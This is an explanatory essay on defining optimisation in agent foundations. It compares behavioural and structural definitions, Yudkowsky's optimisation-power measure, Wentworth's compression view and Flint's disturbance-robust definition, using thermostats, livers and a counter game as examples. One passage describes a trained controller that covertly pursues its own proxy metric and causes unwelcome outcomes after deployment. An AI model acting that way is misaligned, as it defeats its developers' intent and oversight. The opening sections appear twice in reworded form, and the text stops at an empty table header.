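# How to define optimisation, and whether policies and cognitive processes count as optimising systems

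## The question and the terms it needs

In ordinary speech, to optimise something is to make it as good as possible by some standard. Agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that tries to state precisely what agents are and how they reason, uses the word more broadly. *Optimization*, a wiki page from the agent foundations research group Dovetail, describes optimisation as steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states. Researchers disagree about what a thing must be like, or must do, to count as an optimiser.

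A neural network trained to play chess receives a position, returns a move, and wins most of its games. Three things here might be called the optimiser. One is the rule that connects positions to moves, since following it leads to wins. Another is the calculation inside the network, particularly if it compares possible continuations and keeps the best. The third is the network, the board and the opponent taken together, because that whole system tends to reach checkmate for the same side. These answers can differ, because a network could play superbly without comparing any continuations, and then the rule would look like an optimiser but the calculation would not.

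The rule is the network's policy. A policy maps what a system has observed to what it does next, and it is the same policy whatever computes it. Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, call this the agent function and picture it as a table with one row for every possible history of observations. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible observations. If the square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt; otherwise it moves to the other square. A table of that policy for up to three observations needs 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 rows, and one for up to a thousand needs more than 10^602. A three-line program computes the same policy, because the right action depends only on the latest observation.

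A cognitive process is a computation that turns information into a belief, a plan or a choice. Examples include a search through chess continuations and the chain of reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. Very different cognitive processes can produce the same policy.

An objective is a function or an ordering that says which outcomes count as better. A system can serve an objective that isn't represented inside it. Russell and Norvig give their vacuum cleaner one point per clean square per time step and claim that, in this simple world, no other machine can expect a higher score, yet its program contains no reference to points. If each move lost a point, the same machine would do badly, because it keeps moving between two clean squares. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's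 purpose, which is what its designers or its training shaped it to do, from any goal that the system itself pursues. For example, training adjusts the chess network so that it wins more often, but this doesn't settle whether anything in the finished network represents winning.

"Agent" is the loosest of these words. Here it means a system that can usefully be described as observing, acting and having goals. Russell and Norvig define it more broadly, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. *Intelligent Agents*, a set of course slides from James Madison University, accordingly lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. Russell and Norvig concede that even a pocket calculator would qualify, and say they mean the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not for dividing the world into agents and non-agents. *Agency in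 Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, more narrowly reserves "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of agency, which the paper treats as a kind of process. The programmer Simon Willison remarked in March 2026 that the term has frustrated AI researchers since at least the 1990s.

### Why the mathematical definition does not settle it

Mathematics has a clear notion of optimisation. An optimisation problem consists of an objective function f and a feasible set X of candidates that satisfy the constraints. Solving it means finding an x in X that makes f(x) as high, or as low, as possible. *Rethinking Optimization* (2025) describes optimisation this way, in terms of variables, an objective, constraints and the space of solutions the constraints allow. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, uses the square root of two as an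 example. Let f(x) = (x² − 2)² and let X be the positive numbers; f then has its minimum, zero, at x = √2.

This definition doesn't mention any physical system, and the problem has its solution whether or not anyone solves it. To apply the definition to a machine, we have to assign the machine an objective, and without further conditions this is too easy, because some objective fits anything that happens. For any course of events that has occurred, let f be 1 for exactly that course and 0 for every other. What happened then maximised f. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap has an objective of this sort, which is to behave like a bottle cap, and that knowing this is useless.

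Counting only machines that run a procedure for solving an optimisation problem might block the trick, but *Two senses of “optimizer”* (Skalse, 2019) argues that this covers only one of the word's two meanings. In that sense, a computer running a linear program solver, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints, is an optimiser because it solves a problem. In the other sense, a human is an optimiser because humans reliably push their surroundings in some direction.

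Readers challenged this distinction in the comments on Skalse's post. One objected that a solver runs on real hardware, so it always rearranges some matter and acts on its environment. Another replied that to optimise its environment, a system must systematically bring about a certain state of it, not merely change it. That reply seems right to me for ordinary solvers, but readers also raised a harder case.

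## The question and the terms it needs

In ordinary speech, to optimise something is to make it as good as possible by some standard. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety that tries to state precisely what agents are and how they reason, use the word more broadly. *Optimization*, a wiki page from the agent foundations research group Dovetail, describes it as steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states. Researchers disagree about what a thing must be like, or must do, to count as an optimiser.

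A neural network trained to play chess receives a position, returns a move, and wins most of its games. The optimiser could be the rule that connects positions to moves, since following that rule leads to wins. It could instead be the calculation inside the network, particularly if that calculation compares possible continuations and keeps the best. Or it could be the network, the board and the opponent taken together, because that system tends to end with the same side winning by checkmate. A network might play well without comparing any continuations, in which case the rule would look like an optimiser but the calculation would not.

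The rule is the network's policy. A policy maps what a system has observed to what it does next, and it is the same policy however it is computed. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, calls this the agent function and describes it as a table with one row for every possible history of observations. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, so it has four possible observations. If the square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt; otherwise it moves to the other square. A table of that policy for up to three observations needs 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 rows, and one for a lifetime of a thousand steps needs more than 10^602. A three-line program computes the same policy, because the action depends only on the latest observation.

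A cognitive process is a computation that turns information into a belief, a plan or a choice. Examples include a search through chess continuations and the chain of reasoning a language model writes before it answers. Very different cognitive processes can produce the same policy.

An objective is a function or an ordering that ranks outcomes from worse to better. It need not be part of the system that serves it. Russell and Norvig give their vacuum cleaner one point per clean square per time step and claim that, in this simple world, no other machine can expect a higher score, yet its program contains no reference to points. If each move lost a point, the same machine would do badly, because it would keep moving back and forth between two clean squares. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's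 purpose, which comes from whatever designed or trained it, from any goal that the system itself pursues. Training adjusts the chess network so that it wins more often, but that doesn't settle whether anything in the finished network represents winning.

"Agent" is the loosest of these words. Here it means a system that it is at least useful to describe as observing, acting and having goals. Russell and Norvig's definition is broader and covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. They concede that even a pocket calculator could be viewed this way, and they offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. James Madison University's course slides *Intelligent Agents* list thermostats alongside humans and robots. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper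 from the University of Michigan, uses a narrower definition. It treats agency as a kind of process and reserves "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of agency. The programmer Simon Willison remarked in March 2026 that the term has frustrated AI researchers since at least the 1990s.

### Why the mathematical definition does not settle it

Mathematics has a clear notion of optimisation. An optimisation problem consists of an objective function f and a feasible set X, which contains the candidates that the constraints allow. Solving it means finding an x in X that maximises or minimises f(x). *Rethinking Optimization* (2025) describes optimisation in similar terms, using variables, an objective, constraints and the solution space they leave. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, uses the square root of two as an example. If f(x) = (x² − 2)² and X is the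 set of positive numbers, f reaches its minimum of zero at x = √2.

This definition doesn't mention any physical thing, and the problem has its solution whether or not anybody ever solves it. To apply the definition to a machine, we have to say which objective goes with that machine, and without further conditions that is far too easy. For anything that has ever happened, we can define f to be 1 for exactly that course of events and 0 for every other, so that what happened maximised f. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap has an objective of this sort, behaving like a bottle cap, and that knowing this is neither interesting nor useful.

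One could try to block the trick by counting only machines that run a procedure for solving optimisation problems. Skalse (2019) argues in *Two senses of “optimizer”* that this captures only one of the word's two meanings. A computer running a linear program solver, which maximises or minimises a linear function under linear constraints, is an optimiser in the first sense because it solves an optimisation problem, whereas humans are optimisers in the second sense because they reliably push their surroundings in some direction.

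Readers challenged this distinction in the discussion under Skalse's post. One objected that a solver runs on real hardware, so it always rearranges some matter and acts on its environment. Another answered that an optimiser of its environment must systematically bring about a certain state of it, not just cause changes. That answer deals with ordinary solvers, but one reader raised a harder case, in which somebody encodes the workings of the world as a logical formula and asks an extremely powerful solver for the actions that would achieve some goal. If the solver only prints the plan, he was inclined to call it only a problem-solver. If it also carries out the plan, he thought it was an optimiser in both senses. The mathematical problem is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie outside it.

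### Behaviour and structure

A definition of optimisation can depend on what a system does or on how the system does it. Dovetail's *Behavior versus structure* defines behaviour as the function from observations to actions, which is a set of input-output pairs, and structure as the mechanism that produces those pairs. Different mechanisms can produce the same function. The expressions x + x and 2x give the same result through different operations, and quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list by different steps. In general, any computable function has infinitely many programs that compute it.

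The two kinds of definition give different answers about two programs that play a simple game. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of at most twelve, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first program searches. It goes through the legal moves in order, checks whether the opponent could still force a win after each, and returns the first move after which the opponent cannot. If there is no such move, it returns 1. With six counters left, for example, taking one leaves five, and the opponent can win from there. Taking two leaves four, from which every reply loses, so the program returns 2. The second program only stores twelve digits, 1 2 3 1 1 2 3 1 1 2 3 1, and returns the first for a pile of one, the second for a pile of two, and so on.

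The two programs return the same move for every pile, so any definition based only on input-output behaviour must count both as optimisers or neither. Hubinger and colleagues hold that whether a system is an optimiser is "a property of its internal structure", and they require the system to search internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. By that definition, the searching program is an optimiser and the stored row of digits is not.

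Even if nobody can tell the programs apart from their play, the difference between them matters as soon as the game changes. With thirteen counters, the searching program still finds the winning move, but the table has no entry. If the rules change so that whoever takes the last counter loses, the searching program needs only one line reversed, the one that determines who has won when the pile is empty. It then plays the new game perfectly, while nine of the table's twelve stored digits are wrong. Russell and Norvig make the same point about an automated taxi. If the taxi plans its route from a stored goal, one can simply give it a new destination, but if it follows fixed rules about where to turn, somebody has to replace all the rules. This is why Dovetail cares about structure. Agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not carry over to others, but it does when it comes from agent-like structure.

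Russell and Norvig put a full lookup table for chess at no fewer than 10^150 entries, and the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms, so no real chess player is a complete table. This doesn't show that every capable system must search, because a system can avoid storing the table without searching. The vacuum cleaner's program replaces more than 10^602 rows with three lines and never compares two actions. How far behaviour reveals structure therefore remains an open question. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* states the conjecture, not yet in formal terms, that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure too.

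Flint's own definition doesn't fit neatly on either side of the contrast. It concerns how a whole physical system changes over time, such as the chess network and the game together, and it doesn't require a boundary between the optimiser and its surroundings. This is useful because not every optimiser has a chess program's clear inputs and outputs. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside the world it acts on is itself just another physical system, and that the agent's environment is not given as a function that takes the agent's actions as input.

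### The test cases

Eight examples recur in the arguments over these definitions, or stand for kinds of system that the definitions have to sort:

- A bottle cap keeps the water in a bottle, and does nothing else.
- A liver keeps its owner alive and therefore able to earn, though nobody would say that it is working for money.
- A ball set down anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom, without any part that represents the bottom.
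- A thermostat, which Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, discusses beside the bottle cap, senses the temperature and switches the heating, but does not weigh up alternatives.
- A tree grows towards its full size from a seed or even from a stump, and no one part of it is in charge of the growing.
- A lookup table returns stored answers, however good those answers may be.
- A chess program such as Stockfish searches through possible lines of play for moves that lead to a win.
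- A language-model agent, such as the coding assistant Claude Code, writes commands and runs them, and it is hard to say from outside whether any lasting objective guides it.

### Why anyone wants a definition

In 2018 the alignment researcher Daniel Filan described a developer who uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to select a controller, a network that takes in observations and returns actions. Unknown to the developer, the controller chooses its actions by running its own optimisation for some metric that has so far stayed close to the reward. After deployment the metric and the reward may diverge, and the controller may then bring about unwelcome outcomes. Filan therefore wanted a definition of optimisation that one could check against an algorithm's source code, to find out whether the algorithm optimises before running it.

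That rules out several definitions. Filan rejected the idea that an optimiser is whatever one can predict by assuming a goal but cannot usefully predict mechanically, since anyone who has the source code can calculate the behaviour step by step. He also doubted definitions that compare the world with and without the system, and gave the bottle cap and the liver as counterexamples. A year later, Hubinger and colleagues addressed the same concern and used the term mesa-optimiser for a trained model that itself runs a search. Their definition has the form Filan asked for, but it is hard to apply. Anyone who reads the two programs for the counter game can see which one searches, but it is harder to tell whether a trained network does, because all there is to read is a very large array of numbers.

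No definition of an optimising system is generally accepted, as Dovetail's *Defining optimization* notes, and Dovetail's *Defining agents* treats a formal criterion for agents as a research problem too. Alex Altair, who wrote both pages, calls the field pre-paradigmatic in *About this wiki* and asks readers to take his statements about optimisation as opinion. In 2026 a reader of LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate takes place, asked whether there was an accepted threshold between a system that people merely describe as optimising and a real agent, or whether the answer depends on the observer. The reply, in *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, called this an open research question and offered the rule of thumb that a thing is more of an optimiser the more reliably it reaches its target from any starting point and past any obstacle.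 By that standard, the Go program AlphaGo, which always plays to win, ranks above a raw language model, whose behaviour changes radically when the prompt changes.

The proposals themselves conflict, which is better evidence about the whole field than a forum reply and one researcher's wiki. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed a measure of optimisation in 2008, calls optimisation "a viewpoint we take on a process" in *Optimization*, a wiki entry he last edited in May 2026. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as a fact about what happens inside a system, regardless of who is observing it. Even an agreed definition might not give Filan his test, because Dovetail distinguishes a criterion that settles in principle whether a system is optimising from a method for finding out in practice, which may have to rely on approximations or on assumptions about the system.

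## Optimisation as reaching an improbable outcome

Most rooms, left alone, do not stay at a comfortable temperature. If one does so day after day, something is probably regulating it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, turned this kind of inference into a number. The calculation starts by ordering the possible outcomes from worse to better, according to the preferences of the supposed optimiser. It then takes the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened. The optimisation power is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

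optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

Halving the share adds one bit, so an outcome in the best millionth scores about 19.9 bits, a figure that *How to measure optimisation power*, a forum post from 2012, uses as its example. Yudkowsky's measure doesn't involve time, but Dovetail's *Optimization* uses "optimisation power" to mean bits per unit of time, because power in physics is energy per unit of time.

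Suppose a room could be at any of 64 equally likely temperatures, and its owner would be happy with two of them. A thermostat that brings the room to one of those two scores 5 bits, because the chance of reaching a wanted temperature without it was 2/64, or 1/32. If that chance had been 1/8, the thermostat would have scored only 3 bits for doing the same thing.

Yudkowsky compares his measure to entropy, the physical measure of disorder, which never falls overall. He explains that things can still get better because the ordering covers only what somebody cares about. He imagines a switch, set in an unknown position, that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it to the right setting removes one bit of uncertainty, and the second law of thermodynamics requires one bit of entropy to go elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon, so by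 the ordering the world has improved by one bit.

A single score can't distinguish skill from luck. Without a thermostat, the room still hits a wanted temperature one day in 32, and then it also scores 5 bits. Yudkowsky treats the score as a measure of how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimiser, and concludes that highly optimised events are strong evidence of one. A reader objected that this resembles a familiar mistake about p-values. To judge whether an optimiser was at work, we have to compare the probability of the outcome if there was one with its probability if there wasn't. If every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would produce something that good only one time in 1,024. The objection is sound, so we need some idea of what optimisers usually achieve before we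 can infer one from a score.

### What the number depends on

To get the thermostat's 5 bits, we had to choose an ordering, a baseline and a way of dividing the possibilities into outcomes. Yudkowsky admits that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems and offers the measure as an ideal standard. But even with unlimited computing power, reasonable people could make those three choices differently.

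The ordering records which outcomes are better but not by how much. *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) describes two optimisers that reach outcomes of equal utility (a number for how good an outcome is), with the same probability of doing at least as well by chance. The first had nothing much better available, while the second missed far better outcomes. The first seems more impressive, but both get the same score. One reader proposed instead taking the expected utility of what the system did, subtracting the average over all its options and dividing by the standard deviation. This score reflects how much better one option is than another and doesn't depend on the units of utility.

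Stuart Armstrong objected in 2012 that the measure captures how well a system achieves its top goals, not how hard those goals are. He compared a system whose goal is to compose a brilliant sonnet with an otherwise identical system whose goal is to compose one while in the Andromeda galaxy. The measure assigns more optimisation power to the system with the easier goal, though the other is plausibly more dangerous. A reader found this confusing, because a sonnet in Andromeda is a smaller target and should be worth more bits.

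Both have a point. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Sixteen include a brilliant sonnet, but only one of those has it in Andromeda. A system whose goal is just the sonnet scores 6 bits by writing it on Earth. The system whose goal is a sonnet in Andromeda may also manage only to write it on Earth. If 256 outcomes are at least as good as that by its own ordering, it scores 2 bits, but it would have scored 10 had it succeeded. The score depends on how far the system got towards its own goal, so it is a poor guide to what the system could do with a different goal. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski regards the problems Armstrong raises as technical ones that call for better formulae, and thinks the concept itself needs revision for other reasons.

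One of those reasons is the baseline, which Yudkowsky describes both as a random draw from the space of outcomes and as what would happen without optimisation. A summary that LessWrong reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012) mentions only how improbable the goals would be without the process. For the thermostat, the random draw gave 5 bits and the room's behaviour without help gave 3.

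The meaning of "not present" is also unclear. *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* considers removing the optimiser's matter, leaving it in place but inactive, and supposing that the optimiser never existed. An optimiser's absence is fairly easy to imagine for an AI in a box, but harder for evolution or a forest fire. A reader suggested replacing the optimiser's output with random noise. For example, if an AI affects the world only through a one-gigabit connection, it can send any of 2^(10^9) signals in a second, and the baseline treats them all as equally likely. This separates skill from physical power, so a paralysed person doesn't count as less intelligent for being unable to raise an arm.

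The post's author replied that many optimisation processes have no clear output channel, and that random output can be much worse than no output. A car with random controls jerks around and hits things, while a car that does nothing stays still. If random controls would leave the car undamaged only one time in 1,024, a driver who never starts the engine scores 10 bits for keeping it undamaged when compared with random controls, but zero when compared with an empty parked car.

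Demski argues that the problem is much smaller for a search program. The program has an explicit set of candidates and an explicit way to evaluate them, so we can compare its output with a randomly chosen candidate. A heat-seeking missile takes only one path, so we have to supply the alternatives ourselves.

The score can also depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose we split each of the two wanted temperatures into ten finer steps and leave the other 62 alone. If we count outcomes, 20 out of 82 are now good enough, and the thermostat's score drops from 5 bits to about 2. Using probabilities avoids this, because splitting an outcome also splits its probability. But coarse outcomes can still understate the thermostat's success. If it hits the single best temperature out of 64, it scores 6 bits, but if our thermometer only distinguishes eight bands of eight temperatures, we can credit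 it with only 3.

### Targets named after the fact

The ordering is the easiest of these choices to abuse, because we can again fit an objective to whatever happened. If we replace the thermostat with a brick, read the room's temperature, and then call that exact temperature the brick's target, only one outcome in 64 is good enough, so the brick scores 6 bits, more than the thermostat. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* doesn't treat this as a serious challenge to definitions of optimisation, but says a good definition should explain what is wrong with it.

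Yudkowsky considers a coin that is flipped 30 times and gives a random-looking string of heads and tails, and asks how we know that no mind wanted exactly that string. He answers that we should attribute a goal to a mind only if telling someone what the mind wants and how powerful it is lets them shorten their description of future events by more than the length of the message. Naming the string as the target takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits, so the total description is no shorter.

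The same test separates the thermostat from the brick. With 64 equally likely temperatures, a record of the room over 100 days takes 600 bits, at 6 bits a day. If a thermostat keeps the room at one of two neighbouring temperatures, we can name the pair once, which takes about 6 bits because there are 63 such pairs, and then use one bit a day to record which of the two it was. The total is about 106 bits, plus whatever it takes to explain that there is a thermostat. For the brick, we would have to name a new target every day, at 6 bits each, so the record would be no shorter.

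Yudkowsky also requires that no goal-free description of the system be better. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to suppose that it wants to, because "it always lands heads" is enough. He acknowledges that this condition depends on what the observer knows. Other researchers define having a goal entirely by whether attributing the goal to a system helps predict what it does.

### The bottle cap and the liver

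Filan aimed his two counterexamples at definitions that compare how well an objective is met when the system is present with how well it is met when the system is absent or does something random. He counts Yudkowsky's definition and one by Caspar Oesterheld among these.

Without a lid, the water in a bottle would probably evaporate or spill. Suppose an open bottle had a one in a thousand chance of still being full after a month. A lid that keeps it full then scores about 10 bits, twice as much as the thermostat. Filan denies that the lid is optimising anything. It is a rigid object, and the optimiser was whoever designed it to keep water in.

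He concedes that this doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than one that refers to a goal. But he is uncomfortable with this defence, because he thinks some systems should still count as optimisers even though they fall short of their goals in complicated ways that we could easily predict from their source code.

Filan's second example, his own liver, has no such simple description. With the rest of his body unchanged, he can hardly think of anything the liver could do that would make him richer than keeping him alive does. Compared with having no liver, it therefore counts as a superb optimiser of his bank balance. He finds it more accurate to say that the liver detoxifies substances, makes proteins and produces what digestion needs.

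One reader answered that real optimisers produced both objects, since people designed the lid to hold water and evolution shaped the liver. The reader proposed defining "downstream from an optimiser" of some objective, again by comparing how well the objective does with and without the system. Filan replied that this would still put his liver downstream from an optimiser of his income, and natural selection downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns. The reader then added that a system must also be causally downstream from the optimiser. This rules out the Holiday Inn example, since nobody who wanted more hotels brought about natural selection. It helps less with the liver, and it leaves open what makes the upstream system an optimiser.

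Another suggestion was to call the liver a health optimiser, because it affects the money by keeping its owner healthy. But the liver affects health through more specific physical effects, and if we always preferred the earlier link in the chain, we could only ever say that a thing maximises its own exact physical effects. The reader therefore wanted to balance this preference against a penalty for complexity, possibly relative to the concepts we already have. "Keeps the body healthy" is the simplest good description for a layperson, but a medical scientist would find an account in terms of toxins and proteins nearly as simple and much more accurate. If that is right, what the liver optimises depends on who is describing it, which conflicts with Filan's hope for an objective test.

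A third reader required an optimiser to sense the state of something, to have at least two ways of affecting it, and to connect what it senses to how it acts so that some objective tends to rise. On this definition, the lid isn't an optimiser because it senses nothing, and the liver doesn't optimise a bank balance because it senses the blood, which is a very poor indicator of that balance. These verdicts are sensible, but they depend mostly on the added conditions about how the system works and little on improbability. Someone else pointed out that a superintelligent lid would keep the water in against far more kinds of interference than an ordinary one, which is close to the answer Flint later gave. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet found a definition based on a system's mechanism that avoids his counterexamples.

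### Optimisation as compression

Yudkowsky used message length to decide whether a goal is worth mentioning. John Wentworth gave it a more central role in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021), where he showed that maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the expected length of the world's description in a suitable code.

An efficient code uses short descriptions for common things and long ones for rare things. Morse code, for example, has a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". If a model M gives a state x the probability P(x | M), the best code for that model uses −log₂ P(x | M) bits for x.

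Now let X be the state of the world, θ whatever the system can choose, and M₁(θ) the probability distribution over X that results from the choice. Let u be a utility function. Wentworth builds a second model, M₂, out of the utility function:

P(x | M₂) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^(αu(x)) over all states

Here α is any positive number, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Wentworth uses powers of e, which makes no difference.) Better states are more probable under M₂, so they get shorter codes. The code length of a state x is

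−log₂ P(x | M₂) = log₂ Z − αu(x)

and if the world actually follows M₁(θ), the expected code length is

log₂ Z − α × E[u(X) | M₁(θ)]

The choice of θ affects only the expected utility term, which has a minus sign, so the θ that maximises expected utility also minimises the expected description length. Conversely, we can start from any model M₂ and define u(x) as log₂ P(x | M₂).

In the room with 64 temperatures, let the two wanted ones have utility 1 and the rest utility 0, and let α be 5. Then Z = 2 × 32 + 62 = 126. The code uses about 2 bits for a wanted temperature and about 7 for any other. Encoding the temperature takes 6.8 bits on average if the room is left to chance and 2.0 if it has a thermostat, so the thermostat saves about 4.8 bits.

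The expected code length is the sum of the entropy of X, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of M₁ from M₂, which is the number of extra bits we need because our code fits M₂ and the world follows M₁. If the thermostat produces the two wanted temperatures equally often, each component is about 1 bit. When a system can't change the entropy, it can reduce the expected code length only by bringing M₁ closer to M₂, so Wentworth interprets an expected-utility maximiser as trying to make the world look like a particular model.

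He also shows how to keep the entropy fixed by recording more variables. Suppose a system chooses whether a coin or a die determines some result. The die is less predictable, so the choice affects the entropy. But we can instead describe the coin toss and the die roll as both always happening, include both in X, and have the system choose only which of them to copy. The entropy is then the same whatever the system chooses.

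The result connects utility with information theory, and Wentworth hopes it will lead to better foundations for theories of agency. He suspected that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had found the result earlier, and a reader confirmed that the expected code length is one term in Friston's active inference, a theory of how organisms perceive and act.

But this account doesn't identify which things are optimisers. Under a model in which full bottles are very probable, the bottle cap makes the world easier to describe. The brick does the same under a model in which its room has exactly the temperature it actually has. Wentworth explains in the comments that M₁ is an observer's model, that M₂ describes what the world is being steered towards, and that there needn't be a separate optimiser.

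The saving doesn't give us a better unit for optimisation power either. In the thermostat example, α = 5 was an arbitrary choice, and with α = 10 the same thermostat in the same room saves 9.7 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the general criticism that the extra bits are simply extra expected utility, so multiplying the utility function by some number multiplies the bits as well. Yudkowsky's score doesn't have this defect, because it uses only the ordering.

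Wentworth's readers also pointed out that the derivation needs Z to be finite, but Z is infinite if utility is the number of paperclips and that number has no maximum. Wentworth replied that every state then needs infinitely many bits, but that we can still say how many more bits one state needs than another, which is enough to choose between them.

Another reader imagined a world that takes 100 bits to describe, and a person who dislikes a random quarter of its states and likes the rest. Satisfying this person reduces the description only to 99.58 bits. Wentworth thought this was right, because a preference for three quarters of all possible worlds is easy to satisfy. The reader then described a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes and ten heavy rocks. One person wants the rocks in the top row, and another wants them in the bottom row. Both targets are equally small, but filling the top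 row takes far more lifting. Wentworth replied that the energy could have been used for other purposes, so a full description should include the rest of the world, where those purposes lie. That seems a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means the number of bits in a small, isolated description can be a poor measure of how hard an outcome is to achieve.

### Optimising something far away

In *Optimization at a Distance*, Wentworth (2022) considers the case of a rock that supposedly "wants" to do whatever it does. He responds by considering only agents that optimise something far from themselves. He represents the world as a network of causes and effects, and calls two parts of it far apart if there are many layers between them. Someone planning a party, for instance, acts now to influence an event many steps in the future. A rock can at most be said to optimise itself, and it has hardly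 any influence on the room around it.

Distant parts of such a network interact only through a summary, usually small, of the information that survives the layers between them. When a person moves, many molecules in their hair bump into air molecules, but almost none of these collisions matter at a distance. Wentworth therefore counts as actions only what gets into the summary. He acknowledges that he hasn't shown that some systems optimise at a distance and others don't, and adds in the comments that his condition is necessary but not sufficient.

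The liver shows why this condition isn't sufficient. A bank balance is far from a liver, so the liver meets the condition, but it affects the balance almost entirely through whether its owner is well enough to work. This lends some mathematical support to calling it a health optimiser. If the liver affects the balance only through health, the divergence it makes to the balance can't be greater than the divergence it makes to health, because putting two distributions through the same process never increases the divergence between them. By the same argument, though, blood chemistry is a better candidate than health, and the liver's own secretions are a better candidate than blood chemistry. Followed all the way, the argument implies that the liver optimises its own actions, just as the rock did. If we insist on distance instead, we return to the bank balance, so someone still has to decide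 where along the chain to stop.

### Policies and cognitive processes

We can use Yudkowsky's measure to score plans and devices as well as outcomes, by asking how few alternatives we would expect to do equally well. In this sense a Toyota Corolla is highly optimised, although few people value one for its own sake. We can score a policy in the same way.

In the game with up to twelve counters, a policy specifies a legal move for each pile. There is one possible move for a pile of one, two for a pile of two, and three for each of the other ten piles, which makes 2 × 3^10 = 118,098 policies. Against a perfect opponent, all three moves lose from piles of four, eight and twelve, so a perfect policy can include any of them. Each of the other nine piles has exactly one winning move. So 3^3 = 27 policies play perfectly, or one in 4,374, and a perfect policy scores about 12.1 bits. The searching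 program and the stored row of digits have the same policy, so both score about 12.1 bits.

We could also score the games. Suppose the game starts with eleven counters and the opponent plays perfectly, taking one counter whenever all its moves lose. A player who moves at random wins one time in 27, so a win scores about 4.8 bits. Ten wins in a row score about 47.5 bits, though the policy is no better than it was after the first game. Yudkowsky notices the same ambiguity in Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers had to optimise its play only once, but Deep Blue has to optimise every game separately.

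We can score a cognitive process separately by ranking its results instead of what happens in the world. With six counters, the searching program compares three legal moves and returns the only one that wins, which scores about 1.6 bits. The stored digits involve no comparison of moves, so there is no set of candidates from which to calculate a similar score. If nobody made the move, the search would still score 1.6 bits, but its score on the actual game would be zero, just as a system that only calculates and achieves nothing scores zero in *How to measure optimisation power*. A search can also choose the best option according to its own model and still lose because the model is wrong. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski recommends keeping these two evaluations separate, since one concerns the system's map of the world and the other concerns the world.

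Neither score depends on how much work the process took. An early critic of Yudkowsky's measure objected that it ignores the number of trials. Another reader asked about two landscapes of the same size, one with a single hill and one with many. Finding the highest point seems to require a better optimiser in the landscape with many hills, but the share of points that high may be the same in both. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring only the size of the target, and that a problem that is hard for one mind may be trivial for another. A later reader suggested calling the missing quantity "effort".

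To score a chain of reasoning this way, we would have to rank the possible answers and estimate how often the model would have done as well without reasoning. If a language model gets a problem right one time in 16 when it answers immediately, and gets it right after reasoning, the reasoning scores 4 bits. Looking up the answer in a table would also score 4 bits.

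## Optimisation as reaching the same outcome despite disturbance

Yudkowsky's measure gives the same score to a room with a thermostat and to a room that reaches a wanted temperature by luck. But if somebody opens a window for an hour, the room with the thermostat goes back to a wanted temperature afterwards, while the other drifts with the weather. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint treats this kind of recovery as essential to optimisation. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of configurations from any starting point in a larger set, even when something disturbs it along the way.

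A configuration is one complete arrangement of the system's parts, and the configuration space is the set of all configurations. The target set contains the configurations the system tends towards, and the basin of attraction contains those from which it gets there. A perturbation moves the system to a different configuration partway through. In the thermostat example, the system is the whole room with its heater, the basin contains all 64 temperatures, and the target set contains the two wanted ones. In the discussion of his essay, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimisation by the size of the target set relative to the basin. Here that ratio is 1/32, or 5 bits if we take the logarithm as Yudkowsky does. The lucky room does not count as optimising, because it has no tendency to return to the wanted temperatures.

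### The square-root program

Flint's first example is a program that finds √2 by lowering f(x) = (x² − 2)². It starts with an estimate of 1, calculates the slope of f at that point, which is 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts 0.001 times the slope from the estimate. It repeats this until the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸ in size. One step therefore replaces x with

x − 0.004x(x² − 2) = x(1.008 − 0.004x²)

The first step goes from 1 to 1.004, and the program needs roughly 1,300 steps to finish. Suppose somebody pauses it halfway and overwrites the estimate with 10. The next estimates are 6.08, 5.23 and 4.70, and the program still ends at √2. Few programs would recover from a change like this. If somebody overwrites an important variable while a web server is answering a request, the server will probably crash or give a wrong answer.

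Flint claims that the program converges from every number the computer can represent. That is too strong, as a few starting points show:

| Start | Next estimates | Result |
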